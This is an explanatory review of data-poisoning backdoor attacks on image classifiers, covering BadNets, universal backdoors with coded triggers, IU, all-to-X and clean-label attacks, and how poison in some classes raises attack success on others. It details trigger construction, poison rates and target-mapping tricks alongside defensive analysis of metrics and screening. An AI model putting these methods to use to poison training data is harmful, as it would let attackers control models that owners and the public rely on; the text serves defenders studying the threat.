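# Data poisoning and backdoors in classifiers: how poison spreads its effect across classes and how to protect a whole training set

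## Backdoors, poisoned samples and classes

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples, and the model's owner trains on them without noticing. This can create a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model produce an output the attacker chose whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model handles other inputs normally. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, which give each picture one label, or class, from a fixed list.

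Suppose a training set has 1,000 classes of equal size, and only ten of them, such as "speed limit", could get someone killed if a model predicted them wrongly. Guarding only those ten would mean checking 1% of the images. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) concluded in *Universal Backdoor Attacks* that this is not enough, because in their experiments more poison in one set of classes raised the attack's success on a separate set. This effect is called cross-class transfer (in their paper, inter-class poison transferability). How widely their conclusion applies depends on what a poisoned example does inside a model and which class it counts towards.

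### How a classifier learns

A neural network receives an image as a grid of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values, called weights, and passes the results on. The last layer produces one probability per class, and the class with the highest probability becomes the prediction. To find good weights, a training program feeds the network an image, measures the gap between the prediction and the label as a single number, called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats this many times over the whole dataset, without checking whether the labels are correct.

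A network's features are the numbers that its inner layers compute for an input, and the network bases its final decision on them. Early layers tend to detect edges and patches of colour, which later layers combine into shapes. In ResNet-18, a small network that researchers often use for tests, the last inner layer reduces an image to 512 numbers. During training, the network can learn to use any feature that helps to predict the label, whether that is a red octagon or a sticker. The examples that the network gets wrong also change the weights most, as *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) points out, so a handful of strange, mislabelled images can have more influence than their number suggests.

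### The simplest backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the attack that most later work starts from. Their traffic-sign data held 8,612 images in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a small picture about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign in each copy, and changed the copies' labels from "stop" to "speed limit". Then they added the copies to the training set and trained the network.

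The rest of the data had not changed, so the network learned to read ordinary signs much as before. The doctored copies differed from real stop signs only by the sticker, so the network learned to classify a stop sign with the sticker as a speed-limit sign. After that, anybody who put the same sticker on a stop sign could make the model misread it. Gu and colleagues tried a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, and the three models classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

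Clean accuracy, measured on ordinary inputs without a trigger, changed little. It averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the three models, against 90.0% for a model trained without poison, so an owner who tested only on ordinary images would have had little reason to worry. But on clean speed-limit signs, the class that had received the poison, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 76.3% in the bomb model and by smaller amounts in the other two. The averages hid this drop, though three models on one small dataset are thin evidence for a general rule.

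The attacker in *BadNets* was a dishonest contractor who ran the training and could change its settings. Someone guarding a training set faces a weaker attacker, who can only add examples. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that such an attacker can succeed without knowing the model or the rest of the data. Around 50 poisoned samples among some 600,000 were enough to fool a face-recognition system more than 90% of the time. A poisoned sample is a training example that an attacker has added or altered. The poison count is the number of these samples (here about 50), and the poison rate is their share of the training set (here about 0.008%).

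### The benchmark datasets

Researchers mostly test attacks and defences on a few public image collections. Three of these matter most for questions about many classes, such as 1,000 rather than the three classes of road sign. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* is the source of the sizes for CIFAR-10, which has another 10,000 images for testing.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Images per class | Poison count at a 0.1% rate |
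|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 500 | 100 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | about 1,280 | about 1,280 |

CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, Tiny ImageNet images are 64 by 64, and ImageNet-1K images are full-size photographs. The same poison rate means very different things across the rows. On ImageNet-1K, a rate of 0.1% is as many images as one class contains, but only one or two per class if the attacker spreads them evenly.

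A defence that works on ten classes may fail on a thousand, but most defences have been tested on datasets with ten. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a simpler set of handwritten digits. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes.

The same review shows that the 2017 attack still works on newer architectures. Abad and colleagues ran the *BadNets* patch on ImageNet-1K, at poison rates from 0.5% to 20%, against four network designs, including a vision transformer, a newer type that cuts an image into tiles and relates them to one another. With no defence, the attack succeeded about 80% to 83% of the time on average, depending on the design. The transformer's clean accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 82.4% without an attack.

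### Which class a poisoned sample counts towards

In the stop-sign attack, "stop" is the source class, the true class of the input, and "speed limit" is the target class, the one the attacker wants the model to output. Poisoning a class means adding poisoned samples with that class's label to the training set, whatever the images show. A stickered stop sign labeled "speed limit" poisons the speed-limit class. A checker who opens the folder of stop signs will find nothing wrong, because the stickered images are in the speed-limit folder, where they look like labeling mistakes.

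Protecting ten classes means checking every sample labelled as one of them. The poisoned images can originally come from any class. Schneider and colleagues, for example, chose images to poison at random from the whole dataset and relabelled them.

A class is critical if its misuse would do serious harm, and low-priority otherwise. For example, if a face-recognition camera controls the doors of an office, the label of an employee who may enter most rooms is critical, while the label of someone who may enter only the canteen is low-priority. With road signs, the harm depends on the source class as well as the target, because a car also keeps moving when the model reads a stop sign as "parking". A list of critical classes based only on outputs can therefore miss some of the harm.

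### Five attacks on five road signs

As an example, a small dataset might have five classes: stop, give way, speed limit, no entry and parking. The trigger is a yellow square, except in the universal backdoor, which needs a different pattern for each class.

| Attack | What happens to a sign with the trigger | Classes that receive poison |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | Every sign becomes "speed limit" | Speed limit |
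| All-to-X, with X = 2 | Stop, give way and no entry become "speed limit"; speed limit and parking become "stop" | Speed limit, stop |
| All-to-all | Stop becomes "give way", give way becomes "speed limit", and so on round to parking, which becomes "stop" | All five |
| Universal backdoor | Pattern A turns any sign into "stop", pattern B turns any sign into "give way", and so on | All five |
| Clean-label | Every sign becomes "speed limit", but the poison consists of altered photographs of real speed-limit signs | Speed limit |

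*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) defines an all-to-X attack as one with a single trigger, where the output depends only on the true class of the image. The network therefore has to recognise both the yellow square and the sign underneath it, which is harder than learning to output "speed limit" whenever the square appears. On CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 0.2%, the paper's all-to-one attack succeeded 87.8% of the time, compared with 50.7% for five targets and 43.8% for all ten. A better assignment of classes to targets raised success by up to 28 percentage points in the paper's tests.

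A universal backdoor lets the attacker choose the classifier's output during the attack by choosing which pattern to show it. The all-to-all attack in the table doesn't allow this choice, since a yellow square on a stop sign can only produce "give way".

Unlike the other attacks, the clean-label attack leaves the labels of its altered images correct, so it avoids the mislabeled images that can reveal an attacker. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images by how badly their labels fitted. Of the 100 images poisoned in the ordinary way, with wrong labels, about 20 were among the 300 worst.

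Stamping a trigger on correctly labelled images does not work well on its own, though. When Turner and colleagues tried it, even 25% poisoning pushed the attack past 50% success on only one class. A network can already recognise a speed-limit sign from the sign itself, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. Effective clean-label attacks get round this by distorting the images slightly, so that their ordinary content is harder to learn. The attack in *Narcissus* (2022) needed poison equal to 0.5% of the target class and 0.05% of the training set, which would be 25 images in a set the size of CIFAR-10. But when Abad and colleagues ran it on the larger ImageNet-1K in 2025, it succeeded less than 2% of the time on all four network designs. Part of the reason may be that the attacker has few images to poison, because clean-label poison has to come from the target class and a whole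 ImageNet-1K class is only about 0.1% of the training set.

### Measuring an attack, one class at a time

Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. For a single target class *y*, Turner and colleagues leave out the images that belong to *y* anyway:

ASR(*y*) = (triggered test images from other classes that the model labels *y*) ÷ (all triggered test images from other classes)

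When an attack has many targets, Schneider and colleagues report the mean over all *K* classes:

mean ASR = [ASR(1) + ASR(2) + … + ASR(*K*)] ÷ *K*

The mean success rate across classes is a poor guide when only a few classes are critical. Suppose a defender tests the road-sign model with a separate trigger for each class and gets success rates of 1% for stop, 2% for give way, 98% for speed limit, 1% for no entry and 3% for parking. The attacker can produce a false speed limit almost every time, but the mean is only 21%, so a defender who looked only at the mean could think the attack mostly fails. The mean can be even more misleading when there are more classes. If an attacker has complete control over the ten critical classes in a set of 1,000 and none over the rest, the mean is 1%.

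Counting the target class's own images inflates the attack success rate. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that includes them. By that formula, a perfect CIFAR-10 model with no backdoor would show a 10% attack success rate for every class, because a tenth of the test images already belong to it. Including these images also gives the mean rate across *K* target classes a baseline of 1/*K*, because a model that ignores every trigger gives each image one fixed answer, which matches exactly one target. In experiments by Schneider and colleagues, a comparison attack that failed scored 0.1% on 1,000 classes, 0.03% on 4,000 and 0.02% on 6,000, which matches 1/*K* after rounding. One fully compromised class among 1,000 would raise the mean only from 0.1% to about 0.2%, so a defender needs the rate for each critical class,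 and the worst of those rates, before the mean is useful.

### Where a defender can act

A defender can act at four points. Before training, they can screen the training set, which means finding and removing suspected poisoned samples. During training, they can change the procedure so that the network is less likely to learn the trigger. After training, they can search the network for a backdoor and try to repair it, for instance by training it further on trusted images or by cutting out suspicious parts. At prediction time, they can use a filter to check each incoming image for signs of a trigger.

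Some methods aim to certify a prediction, which means proving that it would stay the same under any poisoning up to a stated number of samples. Abbasi and colleagues also use "certification" for guarantees that cover only a restricted family of triggers, such as small patches. Their survey lists attacks that screening the training data cannot catch, because they edit the weights of a finished model or flip bits in a computer's memory instead of altering the data.

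Research is spread very unevenly over the four points. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of published defences start from a finished model (they include filters at prediction time in this group), 33% work during training, and fewer than 5% deal with the data before training begins.

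## How poison in one class helps an attack on another

A backdoor that targets a single class usually takes hundreds of poisoned samples labeled as that class. An attacker who wanted to target all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K this way would have to poison over 10% of the training set, which most owners would notice. The universal backdoor that Schneider and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2024 can target any class, and it succeeds about 80% of the time with two poisoned samples per class.

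The attack needs so few poisoned images because the network learns part of what it needs for each class from the poison in the others. This suits an attacker who cannot choose which images to alter, perhaps because they control only a few of the websites that a dataset's owner downloads from. They may never obtain hundreds of images of one class, but they can use whatever images they have if poison in one class helps with another.

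Schneider and colleagues define cross-class transfer for two sets of classes, A and B, that have no class in common:

mean ASR over A rises ⇒ mean ASR over B rises

To test whether poison in class A helps an attack on class B, an experimenter adds poison only to A, keeps the amount in B fixed, and checks whether the attack on B works better.

### Triggers made of shared parts

The yellow square in *BadNets* is unrelated to speed-limit signs, and the network just memorises the association. In a universal backdoor, by contrast, each trigger describes its target class. The attacker cannot see the victim's network, so they start from a surrogate, a public image classifier whose features probably resemble those the victim's network will learn. They run some images of every class through the surrogate and compress its features into a few that best distinguish the classes (30 in these experiments).

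The attacker then computes each class's average on each of the 30 features and compares it with the average over all classes. The class gets a 1 for that feature if its average is higher, and a 0 otherwise. This gives each class a code of 30 ones and zeros, and classes with similar features in the surrogate get similar codes. The trigger is a picture of the code, for instance a grid of black and white squares in the corner of the image.

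An example with four road signs and three features shows how this helps. The values below are invented, and a real network's features are rarely so easy to name.

| Class | Red | Round | Lettered | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 1 1 |
| No entry | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 1 0 |
| Speed limit | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 1 1 |
| Parking | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 0 1 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 | |

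A white square stands for 1 and a black square for 0. Suppose the attacker heavily poisons the no entry, speed limit and parking classes, but not yet stop. In the poisoned samples, the first square is white only when the label is "no entry", the only one of the three signs with a lot of red. The network can therefore lower its loss by treating a white first square as evidence of red. The second square is white for the two round signs and black for parking, so it comes to represent roundness. The third comes to represent lettering, because it is white for speed limit and parking, which have lettering, and black for no entry, which has hardly any.

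Now the attacker shows the network an image with three white squares. This pattern wasn't in the training data, but the network has learned what each square stands for, and it has learned from ordinary photographs that a red, roundish, lettered sign is a stop sign. If the network only counted how many squares agree with each class's code, stop would score three, no entry and speed limit two each, and parking one. The network would then have little left to learn from a single poisoned sample labelled "stop".

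Random triggers have no such parts to reuse. The triggers for two classes might both have a white first square by chance, but the square would not correspond to anything the classes have in common, so the network would have to memorise each class's pattern from that class's samples alone.

A real network might not add up the squares this neatly. It could instead memorise each of the three patterns as a whole, and then three white squares would have no effect on it. Schneider and colleagues base their explanation on attack success rates, so it is only as reliable as those experiments.

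### Success with a few samples per class

In the main experiment, they spread the poison evenly over all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. They drew the codes in two ways. The patch trigger is a grid in the top left corner that covers 3.8% of the image. The blended trigger divides the whole image into rectangles and tints each faintly in one of two colours. For comparison, they ran the same attack with a random pattern for each class.

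| Poison count (rate) | Samples per class | Coded patch | Random patch | Coded blend | Random blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (0.16%) | 2 | 80.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 (0.39%) | 5 | 95.5% | 2.1% | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| 8,000 (0.62%) | 8 | 95.7% | 100% | 92.9% | 0.1% |

With two samples per class, the coded patch worked four times out of five, while the random patch worked no more often than it would on a model that ignores triggers. Models with coded triggers had a clean accuracy of 68.5% to 69.8%, compared with 68.5% for a model trained without poison, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack.

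The network learned the random patch all at once, and only after about 70 passes over the training data, when it had begun to memorise individual images. An owner who stopped training earlier would have avoided it. The network learned the coded patch gradually, alongside the ordinary features, so an owner who stopped early enough to avoid it would also have lost a good deal of clean accuracy. This is what one would expect if the network recognises coded triggers using features it is learning anyway.

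At eight poisoned samples per class, the random patch overtook the coded one. By then each class had enough poison for the network to memorise its pattern, and the random patterns were all different. But some classes had identical codes, because the 1,000 classes do not spread evenly over the more than one billion combinations a 30-bit code allows. Two classes with the same code have the same trigger, so the network cannot predict both classes from it.

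At the lowest poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 80.1% of the time when the attacker drew the code as a patch and 0.4% when the attacker drew it as a blend. More poison closed most of the gap. The coded blend reached 92.9% at a rate where the random blend still failed completely, so the codes seem to help with faint triggers too, once each class has several samples.

The attack's success varied widely between classes, which the mean rates don't show. With 2,000 poisoned samples, the patch attack had a mean success rate of 81.0% and a median of 98.0% across classes, with individual classes ranging from 0% to 100%. With 5,000 samples, the median was 100% and the lowest class was still at 0%. Identical codes could account for some of the zeros. If an owner had ten critical classes, the attacker would most likely control several almost completely and hardly affect one or two.

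Schneider and colleagues then kept the number of poisoned images at 12,000 and made the dataset larger. They trained a deeper network, ResNet-101, on the 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 largest classes of ImageNet-21K, a much bigger collection of labelled photographs.

| Classes | Training images | Poison rate | Samples per class | Coded patch | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.0 million | 0.40% | 6 | 99.73% | 99.98% |
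| 4,000 | 5.5 million | 0.22% | 3 | 91.75% | 0.03% |
| 6,000 | 7.8 million | 0.15% | 2 | 47.31% | 0.02% |

The paper's abstract describes controlling models with up to 6,000 classes by poisoning 0.15% of the data. The mean success rate for that result is 47.31%, which is far above 0.02% but means that the triggers failed slightly more often than they worked. The success rate on 1,000 classes, also with two samples per class, was 80.1%. It is hard to tell what caused the drop, because the 1,000-class test used a different network and surrogate, and far fewer classes had to share the 30-bit codes.

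### One sample in a class and thousands elsewhere

These figures don't isolate cross-class transfer, because every class had the same amount of poison. To measure it, Schneider and colleagues gave exactly one poisoned sample to each of 100 ImageNet-1K classes, which they called the observed classes. As they added more poison to the other 900 classes, the attack's success rate on the observed classes rose from almost nothing to over 70%. With random triggers, it did not rise at all, so more poison was not enough by itself, and the triggers also had to share parts.

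They also tested how many other classes the attacker needs to poison. They kept the total at 4,600 poisoned samples, with 100 in the observed classes, and divided the other 4,500 among fewer and fewer classes.

| Classes holding the other 4,500 samples | Samples in each of them | Classes with no poison | Success on the 100 observed classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 5 | 0 | 72.77% |
| 600 | 7.5 on average | 300 | 70.45% |
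| 300 | 15 | 600 | 71.78% |
| 100 | 45 | 800 | 67.72% |

The number of helping classes hardly mattered. Having 100 helpers worked nearly as well as having 900, and the small ups and downs are probably noise. Those 100 were only a tenth of the classes, so many observed classes probably had no close lookalike among them. This fits the idea that the network learns what each square of the grid stands for, since 100 varied classes give it plenty of examples of every square in both colours.

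The last row is the most worrying for a defender. Only about 2% of the poisoned images carried an observed label, with one such image in a class folder of about 1,280, but the attack on those classes still worked two times in three. The rest of the poisoned images were in 100 classes that the owner might regard as harmless.

A class's own poison also mattered. When every class held five poisoned samples, the mean success rate was 95.5%. The 900-helper model was almost the same, except that the observed classes held one poisoned sample each, and their mean success rate was 72.77%. Four more samples of its own would therefore raise a class's success rate by roughly 23 percentage points, although the first mean covers 1,000 classes and the second covers 100.

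Schneider and colleagues measured transfer only with the patch trigger. Their blended trigger barely worked at two samples per class, so it isn't safe to assume the 70% holds for faint triggers without a test.

### Linking similar classes on purpose

*IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to triggers that are hard to see, each a faint layer of noise over the whole image. The attacker builds a network that links classes whose codes differ little, with stronger links the more alike they are. A program then generates the triggers for all classes together, so that linked classes get triggers that shift a classifier's features in similar directions. The attacker can adjust how similar the triggers are, whereas in the universal backdoor their similarity was a by-product of similar codes.

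Lin and colleagues poisoned every ImageNet-1K class equally, as in the main experiment on the universal backdoor. They prepared the triggers on a ResNet-18 and tested them on three kinds of network, including a vision transformer.

| Poison rate | Samples per class | IU, ResNet-18 | IU, ResNet-50 | IU, vision transformer | Coded blend, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 2 | 72.0% | 79.4% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
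| 0.39% | 5 | 85.8% | 90.7% | 57.7% | 74.9% |
| 0.62% | 8 | 93.8% | 93.8% | 75.4% | 92.9% |
| 0.86% | 11 | 94.4% | not reported | not reported | 94.3% |

The advantage over the blended universal backdoor is very large at two samples per class but disappears at eleven. Lin and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that once a class has enough poison of its own, the network learns its trigger directly and poison in neighbouring classes adds nothing. The random patch on ImageNet-1K is consistent with this, since it needed no help from other classes at eight samples per class. Cross-class transfer therefore matters most when each class contains little poison, which is also when a checker is least likely to find the poison.

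The blended figures at the three lower rates are identical to those Schneider and colleagues had already published, so they are not an independent replication. The comparison also leaves out the stronger version of the older attack, which used a visible patch and reached 80.1% success at a 0.16% poison rate, compared with 72.0% for IU. The abstract of *IU* mentions a success rate of up to 91.3% together with poison rates as low as 0.16%, but the results show 91.3% at a poison rate of 0.62%.

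The best evidence that the links have an effect comes from a test in which Lin and colleagues varied their number. They did this at several levels of visibility, measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a score in decibels that rises as the altered image gets closer to the original.

| Visibility of the trigger | No links | Moderate links | Many links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 dB (easiest to see) | 83.9% | 93.1% | 82.9% |
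| 30 dB | 15.1% | 91.3% | 77.6% |
| 34 dB (faintest) | 1.1% | 82.0% | 72.0% |

A faint trigger depended almost entirely on the links, but a stronger one worked well without any. With too many links, dissimilar classes got overly similar triggers and success fell again, which Lin and colleagues attribute to interference between the triggers.

The heading of this comparison in *IU* gives the poison rate as 0.062%, which must be a slip for 0.62%, since the paper reports the same 91.3% success rate at 0.62% elsewhere. The difference matters because 0.062% would be only about 800 poisoned samples for 1,000 classes, and a 91.3% success rate would then mean that the attacker controlled many classes without poisoning them.

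Comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-1K gives a rough check on the role of the other classes. With eight poisoned images per class, IU succeeded 23.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 (80 images, or 0.16% of the training set) and 93.8% of the time on ImageNet-1K. Lin and colleagues think that ten classes are too few for the triggers to reinforce each other. That is plausible, but CIFAR-10 images are also much smaller, and each class has about four times as many clean images to outweigh the poison, so the comparison does not show that the number of classes explains the gap. It does suggest that most defences, which have been tested on CIFAR-10, may not have been tested against much cross-class transfer.

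IU with two samples per class almost failed on the vision transformer. Lin and colleagues attribute this to differences between the transformer's features and those of the ResNet on which they had prepared the triggers. The result should not reassure an owner much, because the success rate rose to 75.4% at eight samples per class, and an attacker who expects a transformer could prepare the triggers on one.

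The generating program also rewards triggers that already push a clean ResNet-18 towards the target class. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that such triggers can fool some models that contain no poison, so part of IU's success may not come from the training set. For the same reason, the result of the test with and without links has two possible explanations. The links may help the victim's network reuse what it learned from neighbouring classes, or they may simply lead to stronger noise.

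Success was uneven across classes here too. Of the 1,000 classes, 814 had a rate of 90% or more and 45 were below 50%.

### A class with no poison of its own

Schneider and colleagues conclude that an owner who wants to protect a single class has to protect the whole dataset. Their experiment supports this only for an owner who guards the critical classes but misses a poisoned sample in them, because every observed class still held one. They did not test what happens when the owner removes every poisoned sample with a critical label.

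Lin and colleagues report no test of whether triggers work for classes without poison, although they had models that could have been used for one. In one experiment, 100 classes held 45 poisoned samples each, the 100 observed classes held one each, and the other 800 held none. Testing that model on the triggers of those 800 classes would have answered the question, but the published results cover only the observed classes. No other study of these attacks appears to have run this test.

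No published work so far settles whether transfer reaches a class with no poison. In the road-sign example, the network could recognise the stop trigger before it had trained on any poisoned sample labelled "stop", because it had learned all three squares from the other classes. If real networks work like that, transfer should reach a class with no poison, though perhaps more weakly. But such a network has also trained on thousands of images with a grid in the corner, none of them labelled "stop", so it could learn that a grid rules out "stop". A single poisoned sample labelled "stop" might break that rule, which could make the first sample in a class the attacker's most valuable poison.

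In practice, an owner can seldom be sure that the critical classes contain no poisoned samples. Suppose ten critical classes hold five poisoned samples each, and a checker recognises each one with 99% probability, independently of the rest. The chance of catching all 50 is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%, so in roughly two cases out of five at least one critical class would keep a poisoned sample. If the other 990 classes also held five poisoned samples each and the owner had not screened them, that critical class would be in much the same position as the observed classes, where the attack succeeded 72.77% of the time on average.

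The advice to guard every class holds up for anyone who cannot check the critical classes almost perfectly, at least against visible patch triggers on a dataset with many classes. If an owner can check them that well, because they are small or come from a trusted source, guarding the other classes too is still an untested precaution.

Other groups have repeated only part of the work. In *SFIBA*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared their own attack with the universal backdoor on CIFAR-10, a set of German traffic signs and a 100-class version of ImageNet. The universal backdoor succeeded between 94% and 100% of the time. However, they trained those models without random shifts and crops of the images, which can damage a trigger that depends on its position. They also say the universal backdoor is awkward to use on small images and on datasets with few classes, because its code needs a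 fairly large patch.

In a companion paper, *FFCBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a largely overlapping group ran the attack again at a poison rate of 0.62% on CIFAR-10, a set of 90 animal classes and 100 ImageNet classes. It succeeded more than 99% of the time in every test. The group used networks already trained on other images, a setting that Schneider and colleagues had left open. The attack was easier to notice on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy fell by 3.4 points in one network and 5.7 in the other.

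These runs confirm that the universal backdoor works when other researchers implement it. They do not test cross-class transfer, because every class received an equal share of the poison. A rate of 0.62% on CIFAR-10 is 31 samples per class, and in the original experiments eight per class were enough even for random patches. The central finding, that one sample in a class is enough when other classes contain plenty of poison, still rests on one group's experiments with one type of trigger.

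Two studies from late 2026 looked at a related kind of spread, between source classes instead of target classes. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) tested models that sort images into groups without labels. The experimenters poisoned one class out of ten, then added the trigger to test images from the other classes. The models put 80.5% of these images in the right group, compared with 89.3% of clean images. The trigger lowered accuracy on classes that had never contained it in training, but it gave the attacker little control over where the images went.

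In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. They trained a small network on handwritten digits. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all labelled "7". The training set also contained ordinary, correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified only 9.8% of them as sevens. When they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5%.

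Their explanation is that the poison alone was ambiguous. Every image of 0 to 4 in the training set had both a patch and the label "7", so the network could learn to predict the label from the shape of the digit and largely ignore the patch. With the clean images included, shape no longer predicted the label, so the network had to rely on the patch, which looks the same on an 8 as on a 3.

All the poison was in the target class, seven, so this is not cross-class transfer as Schneider and colleagues define it, but it does affect how an owner should test suspicious data. If the owner trained a trial model without the clean images of 0 to 4, the trigger would fail nine times out of ten on the other digits, and the owner might decide that the 500 images were harmless. If the same images were in the complete training set, the trigger would work on most of those digits.

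## When poisons interfere, or the harm stays in one class

The universal backdoor works because the network can reuse what it learns from one class's poison when it learns the next. In other attacks the poisons interfere with each other, because the network has to learn rules that are easy to mix up. Some attackers try to confine the damage to a single class or a small group of inputs.

### One trigger with several targets

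In an all-to-X attack, the network has to recognise both the trigger and the sign underneath it. Suppose a yellow square should turn stop signs into "give way" and give-way signs into "speed limit". Training on a give-way sign with a square and the label "speed limit" pushes the network towards predicting "speed limit" whenever a square appears, which is the wrong target for a stop sign. Until the network can distinguish the two signs despite the square, the poison for each target interferes with the poison for the other.

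Wang and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using a small white square as the trigger. They assigned classes to targets at random, except in the all-to-all attack, where each class's target was the next class on the list.

| Targets | Poisoned images per target at a 0.2% rate (average) | Success at 0.2% | Success at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 87.8% | 97.4% |
| 2 | 50 | below 72% | 89.2% |
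| 5 | 20 | 50.7% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 12.5 | below 72% | 87.4% |
| 10 | 10 | 43.8% | 86.7% |

Splitting the same 100 images among more targets explains only part of the loss. At the 5% rate, the all-to-all attack had 250 poisoned images per target, yet it succeeded slightly less often than the one-target attack did with 100 images in total.

The success rate of the all-to-all attack is also roughly limited by the network's accuracy on ordinary images, because a network that mistakes a cat for a dog will give the label assigned to dogs instead of the one assigned to cats. A clean ResNet-18 classified 91.7% of ordinary images correctly in these experiments, and this limit accounts for about half of the gap in attack success between one target and ten at the 5% rate.

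The training curves also suggest that the task is harder. With one target, the loss on poisoned images dropped rapidly early in training, but with ten it was higher than the loss on clean images. Several defences look for samples that a network learns unusually fast, which is one reason all-to-X attacks often get past them. In tests with five targets, small patches worked better than patterns blended over the whole image. Wang and colleagues think this is because a blended pattern obscures the content that the network needs to recognise the source class.

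### Choosing which classes share a target

An attacker can recover part of the lost effectiveness by choosing the target for each class more carefully. Wang and colleagues grouped similar source classes, such as cats and dogs, and gave each group a target that looks very different, such as trucks. They measured similarity by comparing the average features of each class in a separately trained network.

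Grouping cats with dogs makes the task easier because their features lie close together, so the network can separate them from everything else with one simple boundary. If the group were dogs and trucks, the boundary would have to enclose two distant regions and leave out what lies between them. Grouping also means that if the network mistakes a cat for a dog, it still gives the answer the attacker wanted.

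Distant targets are meant to avoid overlap between the features of poisoned images and those of real images in the target class, which Wang and colleagues argue interferes with learning the backdoor. For example, if an attacker wants the model to classify triggered cats and dogs as "bird", the poisoned images have features close to those of real birds.

With five targets and a 0.2% poison rate on CIFAR-10, the planned assignment succeeded 73.0% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a random one. Planning recovered about three fifths of the drop in success from attacking five targets instead of one. The attacker didn't need to know the victim's network, since planning with a different architecture or training method changed the success rate by less than 3.3 percentage points.

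The gains were larger on datasets with more classes, where a random assignment is less likely to be good. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the average gain was 25.8 points for ten targets, 17.5 for 50 and 5.7 for 100. On Tiny ImageNet it was 22.0 points for 20 targets and 6.4 for all 200. But neither assignment worked on Tiny ImageNet at a 0.5% rate, which is 500 images for 200 source classes.

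The evidence for grouping is stronger than the evidence for distant targets. On CIFAR-100 with 20 targets, success fell by 23.8 points without grouping and by only 0.8 points without distant targets. The choice of target mattered more with 100 targets, where using random targets instead of distant ones lowered success by 7.1 points. Grouping can't help in that case because every class is its own group.

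Wang and colleagues also trained models on 200 random assignments to two targets. Assignments with tighter groups tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.51. In a similar test of distance with ten targets, the correlation was 0.42, which they describe as not statistically significant.

### When similarity helps and when it hurts

These results are consistent with the universal backdoor, where poisons in similar classes reinforce each other, because the two attacks use similarity differently. In a universal backdoor, similar target classes have similar triggers, so what the network learns about one trigger roughly applies to the next. In an all-to-X attack, the source class determines the output, so poisons in similar source classes reinforce each other if the classes share a target and interfere if they don't.

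In both cases, poison in one class seems to help another when similar inputs should lead to the same or a related answer, and to hinder it when they should lead to unrelated answers. Two classes with identical codes in a universal backdoor are the extreme case. This rule would also explain why too many links between classes weakened the attack in *IU*, but it is an interpretation that neither Wang and colleagues nor Schneider and colleagues tested across both kinds of attack.

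### Keeping many triggers apart

Attackers who want to reach every class without relying on shared parts have to keep the model from confusing the triggers. In *SFIBA*, Yin and colleagues treat this as the main obstacle for an attacker who controls only the training data. They argue that backdoors weaken each other if their triggers are too similar.

An older attack called One-to-N uses a single patch at different strengths, one for each target class, so the strengths get closer together as the number of classes grows. When Yin and colleagues ran it, it succeeded 61% of the time on CIFAR-10, 14% on German traffic signs and 12% on 100 ImageNet classes. The datasets also differ in other ways, such as image size, so the closer spacing may not explain the whole drop.

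SFIBA gives each class a trigger with its own combination of image position and colour channel, and gives neighbouring triggers different shapes. Its average success rate was above 99% on each of the three datasets, even when training included random shifts and rotations that move the triggers. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was at least 99% for every class.

The most direct evidence of interference comes from a small test in which two triggers shared a position and colour channel and differed only in shape. They succeeded 90.8% and 89.2% of the time, on average almost ten points less than triggers in separate positions. When Yin and colleagues instead kept the positions separate and made the shapes the same, mean success on CIFAR-10 fell only from 99.7% to 98.4%. This suggests that separate positions prevent most of the interference, although Yin and colleagues call the decline significant.

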